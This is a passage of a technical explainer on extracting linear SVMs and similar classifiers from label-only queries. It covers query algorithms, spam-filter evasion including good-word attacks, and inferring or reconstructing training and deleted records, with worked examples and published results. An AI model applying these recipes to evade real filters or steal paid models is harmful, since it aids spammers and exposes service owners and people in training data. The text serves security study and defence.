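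For the spam filter, w′ is (0.8, −0.4, −1). If the method needs the label of (1, 1, 0.5), the attacker submits (2, 2). The filter returns "negative", which matches the sign of w′·(1, 1, 0.5) = −0.1. If the method needs the label of (−1, −2, −0.5), the attacker submits (2, 4). The filter again returns "negative", and the attacker flips this to "positive", which matches the sign of w′·(−1, −2, −0.5) = 0.5.

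When t is zero, no input corresponds to the query, so the attacker has to approximate it with a very distant one. Values of t near zero also give extreme inputs. The attacker should first shift and rescale the features so that typical values are around zero and no larger than about 1. Otherwise b can be much larger than the weights, and a small error in the direction of w′ can mean a large error in w.

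If the attacker has already found a boundary point z, it is simpler to submit z + u. Because w·z + b = 0, the label depends only on the sign of w·u, so the boundary passes through the origin when measured from z. The attacker only needs to make u long enough that the small error in z doesn't matter.

### Halving the remaining candidates

At any stage of an attack, the version space is the set of weight vectors consistent with all the labels so far. A query is wasted if every vector in that set would give it the same label. Otto and colleagues show that the attacker can check for this beforehand with a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. For example, if (3, 1) is spam and (2, 2) is legitimate, then (1, 3) must also be legitimate. The step from (3, 1) to (2, 2) lowered the score from positive to zero or below, and the same step again lowers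 it by the same amount.

The ideal query splits the candidates in half, so either label eliminates half of them and provides one bit, the most the counting argument allows. Finding a query that splits them exactly in half is usually computationally impractical, because the version space they form is a region with many faces in a high-dimensional space.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues replace the region with the largest ellipsoid that fits inside it and has its centre on the unit sphere. They prove that any query at right angles to the centre cuts the ellipsoid exactly in half. However, a poor choice among these queries can keep making the ellipsoid thinner without making it shorter, so its volume approaches zero while some candidates remain far apart. To avoid this, they choose the query at right angles to the centre that cuts across the ellipsoid's longest extent. They then fit a new ellipsoid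 and repeat.

In an experiment with 25 features and a target error of 0.0001, the paper's method used less than 3% of the queries that uncertainty sampling needed. Uncertainty sampling is an older approach that picks the input from an existing pool that the current copy of the SVM classifies with the least confidence.

Each new ellipsoid requires solving an optimisation problem. In a simplified version of the method, this took 2 seconds with 100 features and 1,000 past queries, and 14 seconds with 5,000. An attack of 700 queries would therefore take less than half an hour of computing. The attacker can also submit several queries at once, one for each of the ellipsoid's longest axes, which helps if the service answers slowly. The method assumes that every label is correct.

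### Searching one plane at a time

Chen, Hassani and Karbasi (2016), in *Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting*, avoid high-dimensional regions with a method called dimension coupling. It splits the problem into n − 1 searches, each in a plane, where halving the candidates is easy.

1. The attacker takes two features and considers only queries that combine them. The labels of these queries depend only on the part of w that lies in that plane, and the task is to find the direction of that part.
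2. The possible directions form a circle. Each query is at right angles to the middle of the arc that is still possible, so each label cuts the arc in half.
3. When the arc is short enough, the attacker replaces the two features with a single combined one, pointing in the direction just found.
4. The attacker pairs the combined feature with another feature and repeats. After n − 1 searches, one direction is left, and it is the estimate of w.

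For the earlier SVM with w = (2, −1, 0.5), an attacker starting from the boundary point (0.5, 0, 0) can estimate the direction of w to within about half a degree using 18 queries. In the plane of the first two features, w points along (0.894, −0.447, 0), and nine queries narrow the circle to a 0.7-degree arc containing this direction. The next plane contains the direction just found and the third feature's axis. In that plane, w is tilted about 12.6 degrees towards the third feature, and nine more queries find the tilt to the same precision. Combining the two exact directions would give (0.873, −0.436, 0.218), which is proportional to the true weights.

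One planar search to within ε takes log₂(π/ε) queries, rounded up, which is the minimum for two features. But the errors from successive planes can add up. Chen and colleagues prove that the total error is at most 5(n − 1) times the error in each plane. To guarantee a total error of at most 0.01 with 100 features, the attacker therefore has to search each plane to within about 0.00002. That takes 18 queries per plane instead of nine, or 1,782 in total, which is no fewer than the Lowd-Meek procedure needs. The number of queries needed for this guarantee grows as n·log(n/ε), slightly faster than the n·log(1/ε) that Chen and colleagues give as their main result. In practice, the errors seem to accumulate much less than the proof allows.

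In noise-free experiments with 25 and 50 features, dimension coupling had a lower final error than the ellipsoid method for the same number of queries and ran about a thousand times faster. An attacker would prefer it when there are many features, or when some labels may be wrong, because a version of the planar search tolerates random errors. The ellipsoid method is suitable when queries are limited, computing power is plentiful and the labels are reliable.

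### Adaptive retraining

Tramèr and colleagues proposed a method that needs no geometric calculation beyond what standard training software already does. The attacker splits a budget of m queries evenly over r rounds. In the first round, they submit m/r random inputs and train a copy of the model on the returned labels. In each later round, they submit m/r new inputs chosen along the copy's boundary, where the copy is least certain, and retrain it on all the labels collected so far.

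No theorem guarantees how many queries adaptive retraining takes. But every label improves the whole copy, so the attacker has something usable at any stage. An attacker who runs out of queries halfway through the Lowd-Meek procedure knows only about half of the weights. Adaptive retraining is therefore the better choice when few queries are available, or when agreement on most inputs is enough. It is less suitable for an attacker who wants the weights to many decimal places.

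### Measured query counts

Tramèr and colleagues compared these approaches in 2016 on logistic regressions trained on several two-class datasets, with the attacker seeing only labels. A logistic regression outputs "positive" when its estimated probability is above one half, which is exactly when w·x + b is above zero, so its labels have the same form as those of a linear SVM. The query counts should carry over to SVMs reasonably well, although SVM training may produce a different mix of large and small weights.

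One experiment compared the Lowd-Meek procedure with three kinds of retraining, allowing each attack between 0.5 and 100 queries per parameter. The first kind of retraining used random inputs, the second used line searches to find inputs near the target's boundary, and the third, adaptive retraining, also looked for inputs near the boundary. The second and third clearly beat random inputs, and adaptive retraining was the most efficient of the three. It also beat the Lowd-Meek procedure when few queries were allowed, but the Lowd-Meek procedure was clearly the best once there were enough queries for a line search along every feature.

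Running the Lowd-Meek procedure effectively took about 2,050 queries on average and 5,650 at most, or about 50 per parameter. Adaptive retraining needed 827 queries on average to produce a copy that agreed with the target on more than 99% of the tested inputs. These counts aren't directly comparable, because the Lowd-Meek runs probably recovered the weights much more precisely than 99% agreement requires. They used about 50 queries per parameter, and a precision of 1% takes only about 15 per weight when the weights are similar in size.

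Chandrasekaran and colleagues attacked actual linear SVMs with between 13 and 64 features. The table compares dimension coupling with their runs of the Lowd-Meek procedure. The query counts for dimension coupling follow from the ratios they report, and the minimum query count comes from the counting argument for a boundary through the origin. The errors are again distances between the true and recovered weight vectors.

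| Dataset | Features | Minimum for error 0.01 | Dimension coupling, error 0.01 | Lowd-Meek queries | Lowd-Meek error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 13 | 81 | about 113 | 189 | 0.071 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 194 | about 295 | 940 | 0.162 |
| Digits | 64 | 420 | about 717 | 1,879 | 0.665 |

Dimension coupling needed 1.4 to 1.7 times the minimum number of queries. The ratio rises with the number of features, as expected if the errors from more planes add up. All three counts are well below the number the guarantee requires, which is 1,071 for the digits data.

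The large Lowd-Meek errors probably weren't caused by too few queries. The procedure used about 15 to 31 queries per feature, which should be enough for errors of around 0.01 unless many weights were tiny. The 2,050 queries in Tramèr and colleagues' experiment may be a better guide to how many a careful attacker would use.

The ellipsoid method did best, reaching an error of 0.0001 with 400 queries on the breast cancer data (the minimum is 387) and 900 on the digits data (the minimum is 839). Another label-only method could do little better, which is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' finding that dimension coupling is more accurate for the same number of queries. The ranking may depend on the implementation or on the particular weights.

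Chandrasekaran and colleagues stopped each run when the error fell below the target, which they could do only because they knew the true weights. A real attacker doesn't know the weights and has to judge in some other way when the copy is good enough. The researchers also tried stopping when the copy no longer changed much, and reported similar query counts and errors.

At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction, the 900 queries for the digits data would have cost $0.09, and the largest Lowd-Meek attack in Tramèr and colleagues' experiment would have cost about $0.57. These experiments date from 2016 to 2020, and prices may have changed since. The query counts are less likely to have changed, because they depend on the number of features, the weights and the precision, not on the speed of the attacker's computer. The dollar amounts apply only where a query is an ordinary paid prediction.

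## When features are yes-or-no, bounded or hidden

The Lowd-Meek procedure relies on line searches, so the attacker must be able to set each feature to any real value. Many features don't allow that. A word either appears in a message or it doesn't, an age can't be negative, and some services convert the submitted values into other features before passing them to the SVM.

### Yes-or-no features

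If every feature is 0 or 1, the attacker can still find a first sign witness in the usual way. The next step, measuring the other weights, fails because each feature can change in only one way. If that change doesn't flip the label, the weight may be zero, have the wrong sign or be too small to move the score across the boundary. The attacker then has to look for different values of the other features at which the change does flip the label.

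Lowd and Meek prove that deciding whether such a setting exists is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. They start from subset sum, a problem already known to be NP-complete, which asks whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to a target t. They turn the list into a linear classifier:

1. Each number becomes the weight of one yes-or-no feature, and the offset is −t.
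2. One extra feature gets a weight between 0 and 1, say 0.5.
3. A sign witness for the extra feature is a setting of the other features at which switching the extra one on flips the label to positive. The weights switched on must therefore add up to more than t − 0.5 but no more than t.
4. Those weights are whole numbers, so they must add up to exactly t.

Anyone who could always tell whether the extra feature has a sign witness could therefore solve subset sum. With the numbers 3, 5, 9 and 14 and a target of 17, a witness exists because 3 + 14 = 17. With a target of 18, no subset adds up to the target, so the extra feature never affects a label.

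The difficulty is computational, and even an attacker who knew all the weights would face it. It is also a worst-case difficulty. A computer can solve subset sum quickly when the numbers are small by listing every reachable total, so the hard cases need weights with many digits. If a feature has no sign witness, a copy can leave it out without getting any label wrong. The theorem rules out a fast method that works on every classifier, but it doesn't show that a typical spam filter is hard to copy.

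### When exact recovery takes exponentially many queries

Some classifiers with yes-or-no features take too many queries to recover, even for an attacker with unlimited computing power. Suppose a classifier has 20 features and labels an input positive if it has more than ten ones, or if it matches a single hidden input with exactly ten ones.

This rule is linear. It can be written with a weight of 1.1 on the ten features that are on in the hidden input, a weight of 1 on the other ten, and an offset of −10.95. The hidden input then scores 11 − 10.95 = 0.05. Any other input with ten ones includes at least one feature of weight 1, so it scores at most −0.05. Inputs with more ones score above zero, and inputs with fewer score below −1.

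There are 184,756 inputs with exactly ten ones, and any of them could be the hidden one. All other inputs get the same label whichever input is hidden, so querying them is useless. Querying an input with ten ones rules out only that input, unless it is the hidden one. In the worst case the attacker needs 184,755 queries. The counting argument gives a minimum of only 18, but reaching it would take queries that split the candidates in half, and none exist here. With 40 features and a hidden input with 20 ones, the number of candidates rises to about 138 billion.

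A copy that labels an input positive when it has more than ten ones is wrong on one input in 1,048,576. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite a classic result showing that the earlier estimate of about n/ε random examples also holds for yes-or-no features, apart from an extra factor of log(1/ε). An attacker who wants free predictions can therefore still get a good copy.

Some classifiers of this kind are also easy to recover exactly. A filter that blocks any message containing a word from a secret list is linear, with a weight of 1 on each listed word and an offset of −0.5. Lowd and Meek point out that an attacker can recover this rule in n queries by starting from a message that passes and changing one feature at a time. Krivcenko and colleagues consider a classifier that takes a majority vote among k of the n features. The attacker knows that these k features have equal positive weights but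 not which features they are. Finding them takes on the order of k·log(n/k) queries, or about 66 for ten features out of 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

A single continuous feature can remove the difficulty. As with the height function described earlier, the attacker switches on each yes-or-no feature and measures how far this shifts the value of the continuous feature at which the answer changes. If a spam filter starts blocking at 2 links per hundred words, but at 1.4 when a certain word is present, the word's weight is 0.6 times that of one link per hundred words. If the classifier with the hidden input had a continuous 21st feature with a wide enough range, 21 line searches would reveal all its weights.

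### Evasion at no more than twice the minimum cost

Hidden inputs can also make it hard to find the evasion that needs the fewest changes. Suppose inputs have 20 yes-or-no features and the attacker's ideal input is all ones. The classifier labels an input negative if it has fewer than ten ones, and it also labels one hidden input with exactly ten ones negative. The hidden input is only ten changes from the ideal, but finding it can take as many queries as before. The attacker can instead use any input with nine ones, which is also labelled negative and takes 11 changes.

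Lowd and Meek turn this willingness to settle for slightly more into a general method. It assumes that every change costs the same, so the cost of a message is the number of features in which it differs from the ideal one. The attacker starts from any negative example and does the following:

1. Undo each change in turn, and keep it undone if the label stays negative.
2. Try replacing each pair of changes with a single new one, again keeping any replacement that leaves the label negative.
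3. Repeat both steps until neither helps.

Each success reduces the number of changes by one, so the method has to stop. Lowd and Meek prove that the final message has at most twice the minimum number of changes. To see why, suppose the current message has more than twice as many changes as the optimal one, and leave out any changes the two share. The optimal message's m remaining changes must together lower w·x + b by at least some amount D, so the most effective one lowers it by at least D/m.

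The current message has more than 2m other changes. The attacker has already tried undoing each of them, so if any one is missing, the rest must lower the sum by less than D. Any 2m of them can be grouped into m pairs. Together these pairs lower the sum by less than D, so at least one pair lowers it by less than D/m. Replacing that pair with the most effective change from the negative message with the fewest changes keeps the label negative and uses one fewer change. The method tries every such swap, so it can't have finished yet.

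It can stop before reaching the fewest possible changes, though. Suppose an ideal spam message scores 10, and the smallest change that gets it past the filter is to add two words that each lower the score by 5. The attacker's current message uses three words that each lower it by 4. Removing one leaves a score of 2, and swapping two of them for one of the better words leaves a score of 1. The filter blocks both versions, so the attacker stops at three changes instead of two.

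The proof doesn't cover unequal costs, because replacing two cheap changes with one expensive change can raise the total.

### The 2005 spam experiment

Lowd and Meek tested a faster version of this method on two filters trained on the Hotmail messages. One was a naive Bayes filter, which sets each word's weight by comparing how often the word appears in spam and in legitimate mail. The other was a maximum entropy filter, which is a logistic regression. Both are linear classifiers, though neither is an SVM. Lowd and Meek set each threshold so that the filter blocked 10% of legitimate mail.

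The simulated spammer could add or remove words from one of three lists: 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 most common English words in the training data, or 1,000 random English words that the filter used. Each word changed counted as one unit of cost. To save queries, the spammer kept a record of failed changes and tested only some of the possible pairs. Lowd and Meek ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and list.

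| Filter | Word list | Median words changed | Median cost relative to minimum | Median queries | Maximum queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Dictionary | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes | Common | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Naive Bayes | Random | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy | Dictionary | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy | Common | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
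| Maximum entropy | Random | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

The worst cost in every row was 1.5 times the minimum, below the guaranteed limit of twice the minimum. The table omits runs that never found a first sign witness, which were more common against maximum entropy than against naive Bayes.

The median number of queries is between 5 and 25 per word on the list, similar to the number a line search needs per feature. The totals are high mainly because the lists are long. A spammer who starts with 1,000 words instead of 23,000 needs about a tenth of the queries and ends up changing only a few more words. Even so, 9,000 queries means sending 9,000 test emails to disguise one message.

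### Good-word attacks

A spammer with many messages to send would rather have one list of words that works for all of them. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek tested ways to build such a list against the same two kinds of filter. They measured each list by how many of its words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

Without feedback from the filter, a spammer has to guess which words to add, and the best list depends on the type of filter. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because spammers were already padding their messages with them. Words common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better. The best list against naive Bayes came from Reuters news articles and took 112 words, but the same list took 735 against maximum entropy. A list from Usenet discussion groups took 149 words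 against maximum entropy and 257 against naive Bayes.

When the spammer could query the filter, 30 words were enough against either filter. The spammer first finds a sign witness, which gives a message that the filter only just blocks. They then add dictionary words to this message one at a time, using one query per word, and any word that gets the message through is a good word.

To find the best of these words, the spammer compares them with bad words, which count against a message. They add one bad word and one good word to the barely blocked message. If it now gets through, the good word has the larger weight. Repeating this with other words gradually ranks the good words by weight, so the spammer can pick the top 30 without learning the actual weights.

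The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter, but it had more extreme weights. Its best single word could cover 63% of the distance to the threshold for a typical blocked message, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek note that maximum entropy filters, like SVMs, are trained to model the boundary between the classes, so the maximum entropy results are probably the better guide to a linear SVM.

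### Bounded ranges

A continuous feature usually has a minimum and a maximum permitted value. A line search from a point with gap g finds the crossing for feature i at a distance of g/|wᵢ|. If the feature can move only a distance R before it reaches its limit, the label flips only when |wᵢ| is at least g/R. For smaller weights, the service either rejects the query or returns the same label all the way to the limit. An attacker who concludes from this that the weight is zero will drop a feature that the model uses.

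The attacker can fix this by starting closer to the boundary. Halving the gap g halves the distance to every crossing, but the attacker must then know the gap more precisely. Let the first feature's weight be 1, and suppose the attacker has located the boundary along that feature to within r. The gap is then uncertain by r, which causes a relative error of about r/g in every other weight. To keep this error below ε, g must be at least r/ε, but the crossing for feature i is in range only if g is at most R|wᵢ|. Both conditions can hold only if |wᵢ| is at least r/(εR).

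This is a minor problem if the service accepts values with many decimal places, because one more bisection query halves r. But if the service rounds its inputs, r can't go below the size of the rounding step.

If every feature of the earlier SVM, with w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1, must lie between 0 and 1 and have at most two decimal places, the usual starting point, (−0.5, 0, 0), is out of range. On the attacker's scale, the weights are (1, −0.5, 0.25) and the boundary crosses the x₁ axis at 0.5. The attacker can instead start from (0.4, 0, 0), which has a gap of 0.1, and find the crossing for x₃ at 0.4. From that point, x₂ would have to fall below zero to reach the boundary, so for x₂ the attacker can start from (0.6, 0, 0), on the positive side, and reach the boundary by raising x₂ to 0.2.

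With two decimal places, a gap of 0.1 is uncertain by about 10%. The attacker can reduce the uncertainty to 4% by increasing the gap to 0.25, beyond which the crossing for x₃ goes out of range. If the weight of x₃ were 0.05 instead of 0.25, the gap could be at most 0.05, and the uncertainty would be 20%. Yes-or-no features are the extreme case, since the range and the step are both 1.

Bisecting between two genuine examples keeps every query within the permitted range, but rounding still limits how precisely the attacker can locate the boundary. A feature whose weight is too small to measure rarely decides a label by itself, so leaving it out of the copy usually does little harm. Hundreds of such features can matter together, but the attacker can change them all at once and measure their combined effect.

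### Hidden preprocessing

Many services rescale features before using them, for example by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. The attacker doesn't need to know about the rescaling, because the recovered weights include it and give the right label for any raw input. If a service subtracts 40 from an age and divides by 10, a weight of 3 on the result is the same as a weight of 0.3 per year, with the offset lowered by 12. Tramèr and colleagues point this out for linear SVMs and other models with a linear first layer.

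If a classifier divides each input by its own length, as text classifiers often do, the label depends on the sign of w·x + b‖x‖, so the boundary is curved unless b is zero. An attacker who assumes a flat boundary will get different weights from different starting points.

One-hot encoding causes more trouble. It replaces a category, such as a country, with one yes-or-no feature per country, exactly one of which is 1. The attacker can submit only a country's name, so they can't run a line search along the encoded features. Tramèr and colleagues note that this defeats the Lowd-Meek procedure. But they saw no major loss of accuracy when they applied adaptive retraining to logistic regressions behind one-hot encoding. They left a detailed study for later.

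An attacker with access to a continuous feature can also compare countries by how far each one moves the boundary crossing along that feature. This gives only the differences between the countries' weights, which is enough because adding 1 to every country's weight and subtracting 1 from the offset leaves every label unchanged.

Numeric features can also be turned into categories. In 2016, Amazon's service by default divided each numeric feature into bins that held equal shares of the training data, and gave each bin its own weight. Moving a value within a bin then has no effect, and the label may flip at one bin edge and flip back at another. An attacker would notice that searches from different starting points keep ending at the same few values. Tramèr and colleagues located the bin edges with line searches, but they relied on confidence scores, which change at almost every edge. An attacker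 who sees only labels can detect an edge only from a starting point so close to the boundary that crossing the edge flips the label.

If the attacker doesn't know which preprocessing a service uses, Tramèr and colleagues suggest building a copy under each plausible assumption and checking which copy best matches the service on a set of test queries. The attacker can reuse the same answers for every copy, so testing more assumptions requires more computing time but few or no extra queries.

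### Kernel SVMs and neural networks

A kernel SVM has a curved boundary, so the weights measured at one point don't apply elsewhere. If an attacker treats it as linear, adding queries will eventually stop reducing the copy's disagreement with the original.

With a polynomial kernel, the attacker can't run line searches along the added powers and products of the features, but they can still solve for the boundary from points on it. They compute the powers and products for each point, which gives them one linear equation. For 20 features and a kernel of degree 2, the expanded list has 230 entries, so 230 well-spread boundary points are enough. Finding each point with ten halvings takes 2,300 queries in total. For degree 3, the list has 1,770 entries.

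This doesn't work for the more common radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which bases each prediction on the input's distance from every support vector. Its expanded feature list is infinite, so the attacker can't solve for a finite set of weights and has to retrain a copy instead. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues used adaptive retraining to copy RBF SVMs with over 99% accuracy after an average of 2,050 queries.

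By 2019, Chandrasekaran and colleagues had reduced the number of queries. Their attacker generates many random inputs and scores them with the current copy, which takes no queries. It then submits only the input closest to the copy's boundary and retrains the copy.

| Dataset | Adaptive retraining: queries | Accuracy | Newer method: queries | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 11,301 | 98.5% | 1,001 | 94.5% |
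| Breast cancer | 1,101 | 99.3% | 119 | 96.4% |
| Adult | 10,901 | 97.0% | 48 | 98.2% |
| Diabetes | 901 | 98.5% | 166 | 94.8% |

The newer method produced a less accurate copy on three of the four datasets, so part of the saving in queries came from stopping sooner. The 48 queries for the Adult data are surprisingly few, and may mean that the target gave nearly all the test inputs the same label.

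Attacks that use only labels now work on some neural networks too. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, attacked networks of ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their weighted input is negative. The decision boundary of such a network is made of flat pieces and bends where a neuron switches on or off. Their attack follows the boundary from bend to bend, using the bends to work out the weights layer by layer. They recovered a network with 935,370 parameters, trained to classify small photographs. But *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) shows that a single neuron that is almost always on can block the attack, and that finding where such a neuron switches off becomes exponentially harder as networks get deeper. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction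 on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) removes a different bottleneck, sorting the bends by neuron, and reports a speed-up of several orders of magnitude on fully connected networks and on LeNet-5, a small image classifier.

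## What an attacker gains from the boundary

An attacker who has recovered w and b can work out how to change any input so that the SVM misclassifies it, without sending another query. A customer can use w and b to classify inputs without paying for the service. It is sometimes also possible to infer facts about the training data from the weights.

### The shortest way across

Suppose an input x has a positive sum, s = w·x + b, and the attacker wants to reduce it to zero. Adding a vector d to the input changes the sum by w·d, so the attacker needs w·d = −s. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |w·d| is at most ‖w‖‖d‖, with equality only when d is parallel to w. The shortest d therefore points in the opposite direction to w and has length s/‖w‖.

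For the earlier SVM with w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1, the input (3, 1, 2) has a sum of 6 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 5. The length of w is √5.25, or about 2.29, so the boundary is 2.18 away. The shortest move to the boundary lowers x₁ by 1.90, raises x₂ by 0.95 and lowers x₃ by 0.48.

This move changes every feature a little, which suits an attacker who wants to keep the overall change small. Under Lowd and Meek's weighted cost, the attacker again changes only the feature with the highest weight-to-cost ratio, at a cost of |s|·aᵢ/|wᵢ|. If every feature has a cost of 1 per unit, the attacker lowers x₁ by 5/2 = 2.5, because raising x₂ would take 5 units and lowering x₃ would take 10. The straight-line move is shorter, but its weighted cost is 3.33. If x₁ can't be changed, the attacker raises x₂ instead.

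An attacker can recover only the rescaled weights (1, −0.5, 0.25) and offset −0.5 from labels, but these give the same distance, 2.5/1.146 = 2.18, and the same single-feature change, 2.5/1 = 2.5 units of x₁.

Having the weights also makes it easy to switch between ways of measuring the size of a change. An attacker who wants to minimize the largest change to any one feature would shift all three features by 5/(2 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.43. Searching by query is less flexible. Nelson and colleagues show that an attacker who knows only that the positive region is convex can need a number of queries exponential in the number of features to find an evasion close to the minimum Euclidean distance.

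### One copy, any number of messages

A spammer who finds an evasion by trial and error has to start again, at least in part, when the message changes. With a copy of the boundary, the spammer can disguise every future message offline, so the owner sees no queries.

Knowing the boundary saves the most queries when the features are yes-or-no, where Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer needed thousands of queries to disguise a single message. A spammer who knows the weights can make word changes in order of how much each one lowers the sum, largest first, until the sum is no longer positive. If the spammer considers every change equally bad, this gives the fewest changes possible. If some changes are worse than others, choosing the best set is a version of the knapsack problem, which can be hard in the worst case but requires no queries.

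Copying the boundary can also reveal less about the attacker's goal. Nelson and colleagues point out that a search starting from the attacker's ideal message makes that goal much easier to guess. Someone extracting the boundary can use unrelated messages instead and hide the real one from the owner until it is ready to send.

*'Security Theater'* (Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu, 2018) compared two ways of generating many inputs that evade a classifier. In the anchor points attack, the attacker collects inputs that the classifier accepts and generates variations on them. In the reverse engineering attack, the attacker trains a copy of the classifier and uses it to generate new inputs. A blocklist that catches near-duplicates could stop the anchor points attack. The reverse engineering attack needs more queries but is harder to detect and to counter by retraining.

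Across ten datasets, three of them from cybersecurity, more than 95% of the attack inputs got past the classifiers on average, even though the classifiers appeared more than 90% accurate to their owners. These attackers would use any input the classifier accepted. A spammer also needs the message to sell something, so the success rate for useful messages could be much lower.

At least one commercial email filter has been vulnerable to a similar attack. The vulnerability record CVE-2019-20634 describes how an attacker could collect the scores that Proofpoint's email protection wrote into message headers, train a copy on them and use it to write emails that scored better. The attacker would have scores as well as labels, and the record doesn't describe the filter as linear.

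### How much an exact copy adds

An attacker whose weight vector is off by an angle θ moves in a slightly wrong direction. Each unit of distance lowers the sum by ‖w‖cos θ instead of ‖w‖, so the move must be 1/cos θ times as long. The table compares this factor with θ/π, the earlier formula for the share of labels a copy would get wrong with Gaussian inputs and a boundary through the origin.

| Angle between true and recovered weights | Extra length of the evasive move | Share of labels wrong |
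|---|---|---|
| 1° | 0.02% | 0.6% |
| 10° | 1.5% | 5.6% |
| 39° | 29% | 22% |

A 10-degree error in the copied boundary barely matters to a spammer, but it mislabels one input in 18, which a customer who wants to replace the service may not accept. The worst copy in Chandrasekaran and colleagues' runs was off by about 39 degrees, and even that would lengthen a spammer's move across the boundary by less than a third.

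These figures assume that the attacker can query the real SVM to see when the label flips. An attacker working offline also has to estimate how far to move, so an angular error matters more. Suppose the attacker knows that (0.5, 0, 0) is on the boundary and has a copy that passes through this point with a 10-degree error. In the worst case, the copy puts the boundary 1.71 away from (3, 1, 2), but the attacker has to move 2.22, or 30% further, to reach the real one. With a 1-degree error, moving about 2% further is enough.

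A close copy of the boundary is therefore nearly as good as an exact one for evasion, if the attacker adds a small safety margin or sends a few test messages. Sethi and colleagues argue that even a linear approximation to a curved boundary is enough, because an attacker can make up for the failures by sending more messages.

More precision is worth the extra queries when an attacker wants to replace the service, compare two versions of a model or look for traces of training data in small weights. With the Lowd-Meek procedure, each extra decimal digit takes only three or four more queries per feature, or about 330 in total for an SVM with 100 features.

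### Traces of the training data

Training makes w a weighted sum of the training points, w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ. Here yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the class of point i, and αᵢ is between 0 and C and is zero unless point i is a support vector. The weight of feature j is therefore Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢⱼ. If feature j is 1 when a message contains a certain word and 0 otherwise, and no training message contains that word, then every term is zero and so is the weight.

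A non-zero weight on a rare word thus shows that the word occurred in the training set. A negative weight can come only from legitimate messages, so if a spam filter has a negative weight on an unusual surname, at least one legitimate training message contained that name. This could matter if the owner trained the filter on private mail.

Exact weights can also help reveal which words appeared together in a training message. If a word occurs in only one training message, its weight is αᵢ or −αᵢ, so all the words unique to that message have the same weight. If a surname, a small town and the name of a disease all have a weight of exactly −0.0317, they may well come from the same message. The evidence is weaker if the shared weight is the largest in magnitude among rare words, because every message that falls short of its edge of the margin has the same αᵢ, equal to C.

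These inferences hold only if each feature simply records whether a word is present and training did not start from existing weights. The attacker must also measure the word's weight. If the classifier returns only labels, the attacker has to find a message so close to the boundary that adding the word changes its label.

A weight of zero proves much less, because the word may have occurred only in messages that were not support vectors, or its contributions from spam and legitimate mail may have cancelled out.

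The weights also don't identify the training points in general. The two-feature spam filter has the support vectors (3, 1) and (1, 2), but training on (4, 3) and (2, 4) instead would give the same w and b, because both points move by the same amount parallel to the boundary. The weights don't show how many messages the owner used either.

Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, tested whether an attacker can tell if a particular record was in a linear model's training set. They ran a leading membership test on US census survey data about income. The test compares the target model with 64 models trained on similar data, and its results were close to random guessing. Most survey answers are common ones, though, so the finding is less reassuring for text with rare words.

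Preprocessing can leak information too. Tramèr and colleagues note that the bin edges they recovered from Amazon's service reveal how the training data are distributed. With ten bins for income, for example, the edges are the training set's income deciles.

### Comparing two versions of a model

An attacker who has the model from before and after a change to its training data can learn much more. Such changes happen when people ask a company to delete their data and the company retrains the model without that data, which is called machine unlearning.

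Suppose the training software treats b as the weight of an extra feature that always equals 1, no training point lies exactly on an edge of the margin, and none crosses an edge when a record is deleted. Then (w, b) equals C times the sum of yᵢ(xᵢ, 1) over the points on the wrong side of their class's margin edge. Deleting one of those points subtracts C·y·(x, 1) from (w, b).

If C is 0.01 and the deleted record is a spam message at (4, 2), the two weights fall by 0.04 and 0.02 and the offset falls by 0.01. An attacker who doesn't know C can still recover the message by dividing the changes in the weights by the change in the offset, which gives (4, 2).

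Real SVMs usually have some points on the edge of the margin, and after a deletion these pull the weights in directions other than that of the deleted record. Bertran and colleagues correct for such effects. For linear regression, they show that multiplying the change in the weights by a matrix describing how the features vary together in the training data gives a vector proportional to the deleted record. The attacker can estimate this matrix from similar public data. The constant feature then fixes the scale, as in the example.

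The reconstructions from linear regression were nearly perfect. Those from linear SVMs trained with squared shortfalls, for which the calculation is only approximate, were less accurate, but many still closely resembled the deleted records. The attack also beat simple guesses based on public data in all three states tested. The company had fully retrained the model in every simulation, so careless deletion did not cause the leak.

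Gao, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning*, study the easier task of telling deleted records from others. Models usually fit their training data better than other data, so an attacker can look for the record that the model fits worse after the update. Gao and colleagues found that simple attacks of this kind worked on a variety of models and datasets.

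Doing this to an SVM using queries alone would be harder, because Bertran and colleagues gave their attacker the exact parameters of both models. Deleting one of 10,000 records may change the weights by only about one part in 10,000, so the attacker's two copies would have to be considerably more precise than that. Going from a precision of 1% to one in a million takes about 13 more queries per feature for each copy, which is practical if the service accepts inputs with enough decimal places.

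The unknown scale is a bigger obstacle for an attacker who sees only labels. Without knowing how the scales of the two models compare, the attacker can't subtract one set of weights from the other. Trying every possible ratio gives a line of candidate records, and the attacker would need other information to choose among them, such as the fact that age must be a whole number.

Deleting a record that was not a support vector cannot be detected from the boundary, because the boundary does not move. If the owner adds or removes thousands of records at once, the change in the weights combines all their effects.

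### Kernel models and their stored examples

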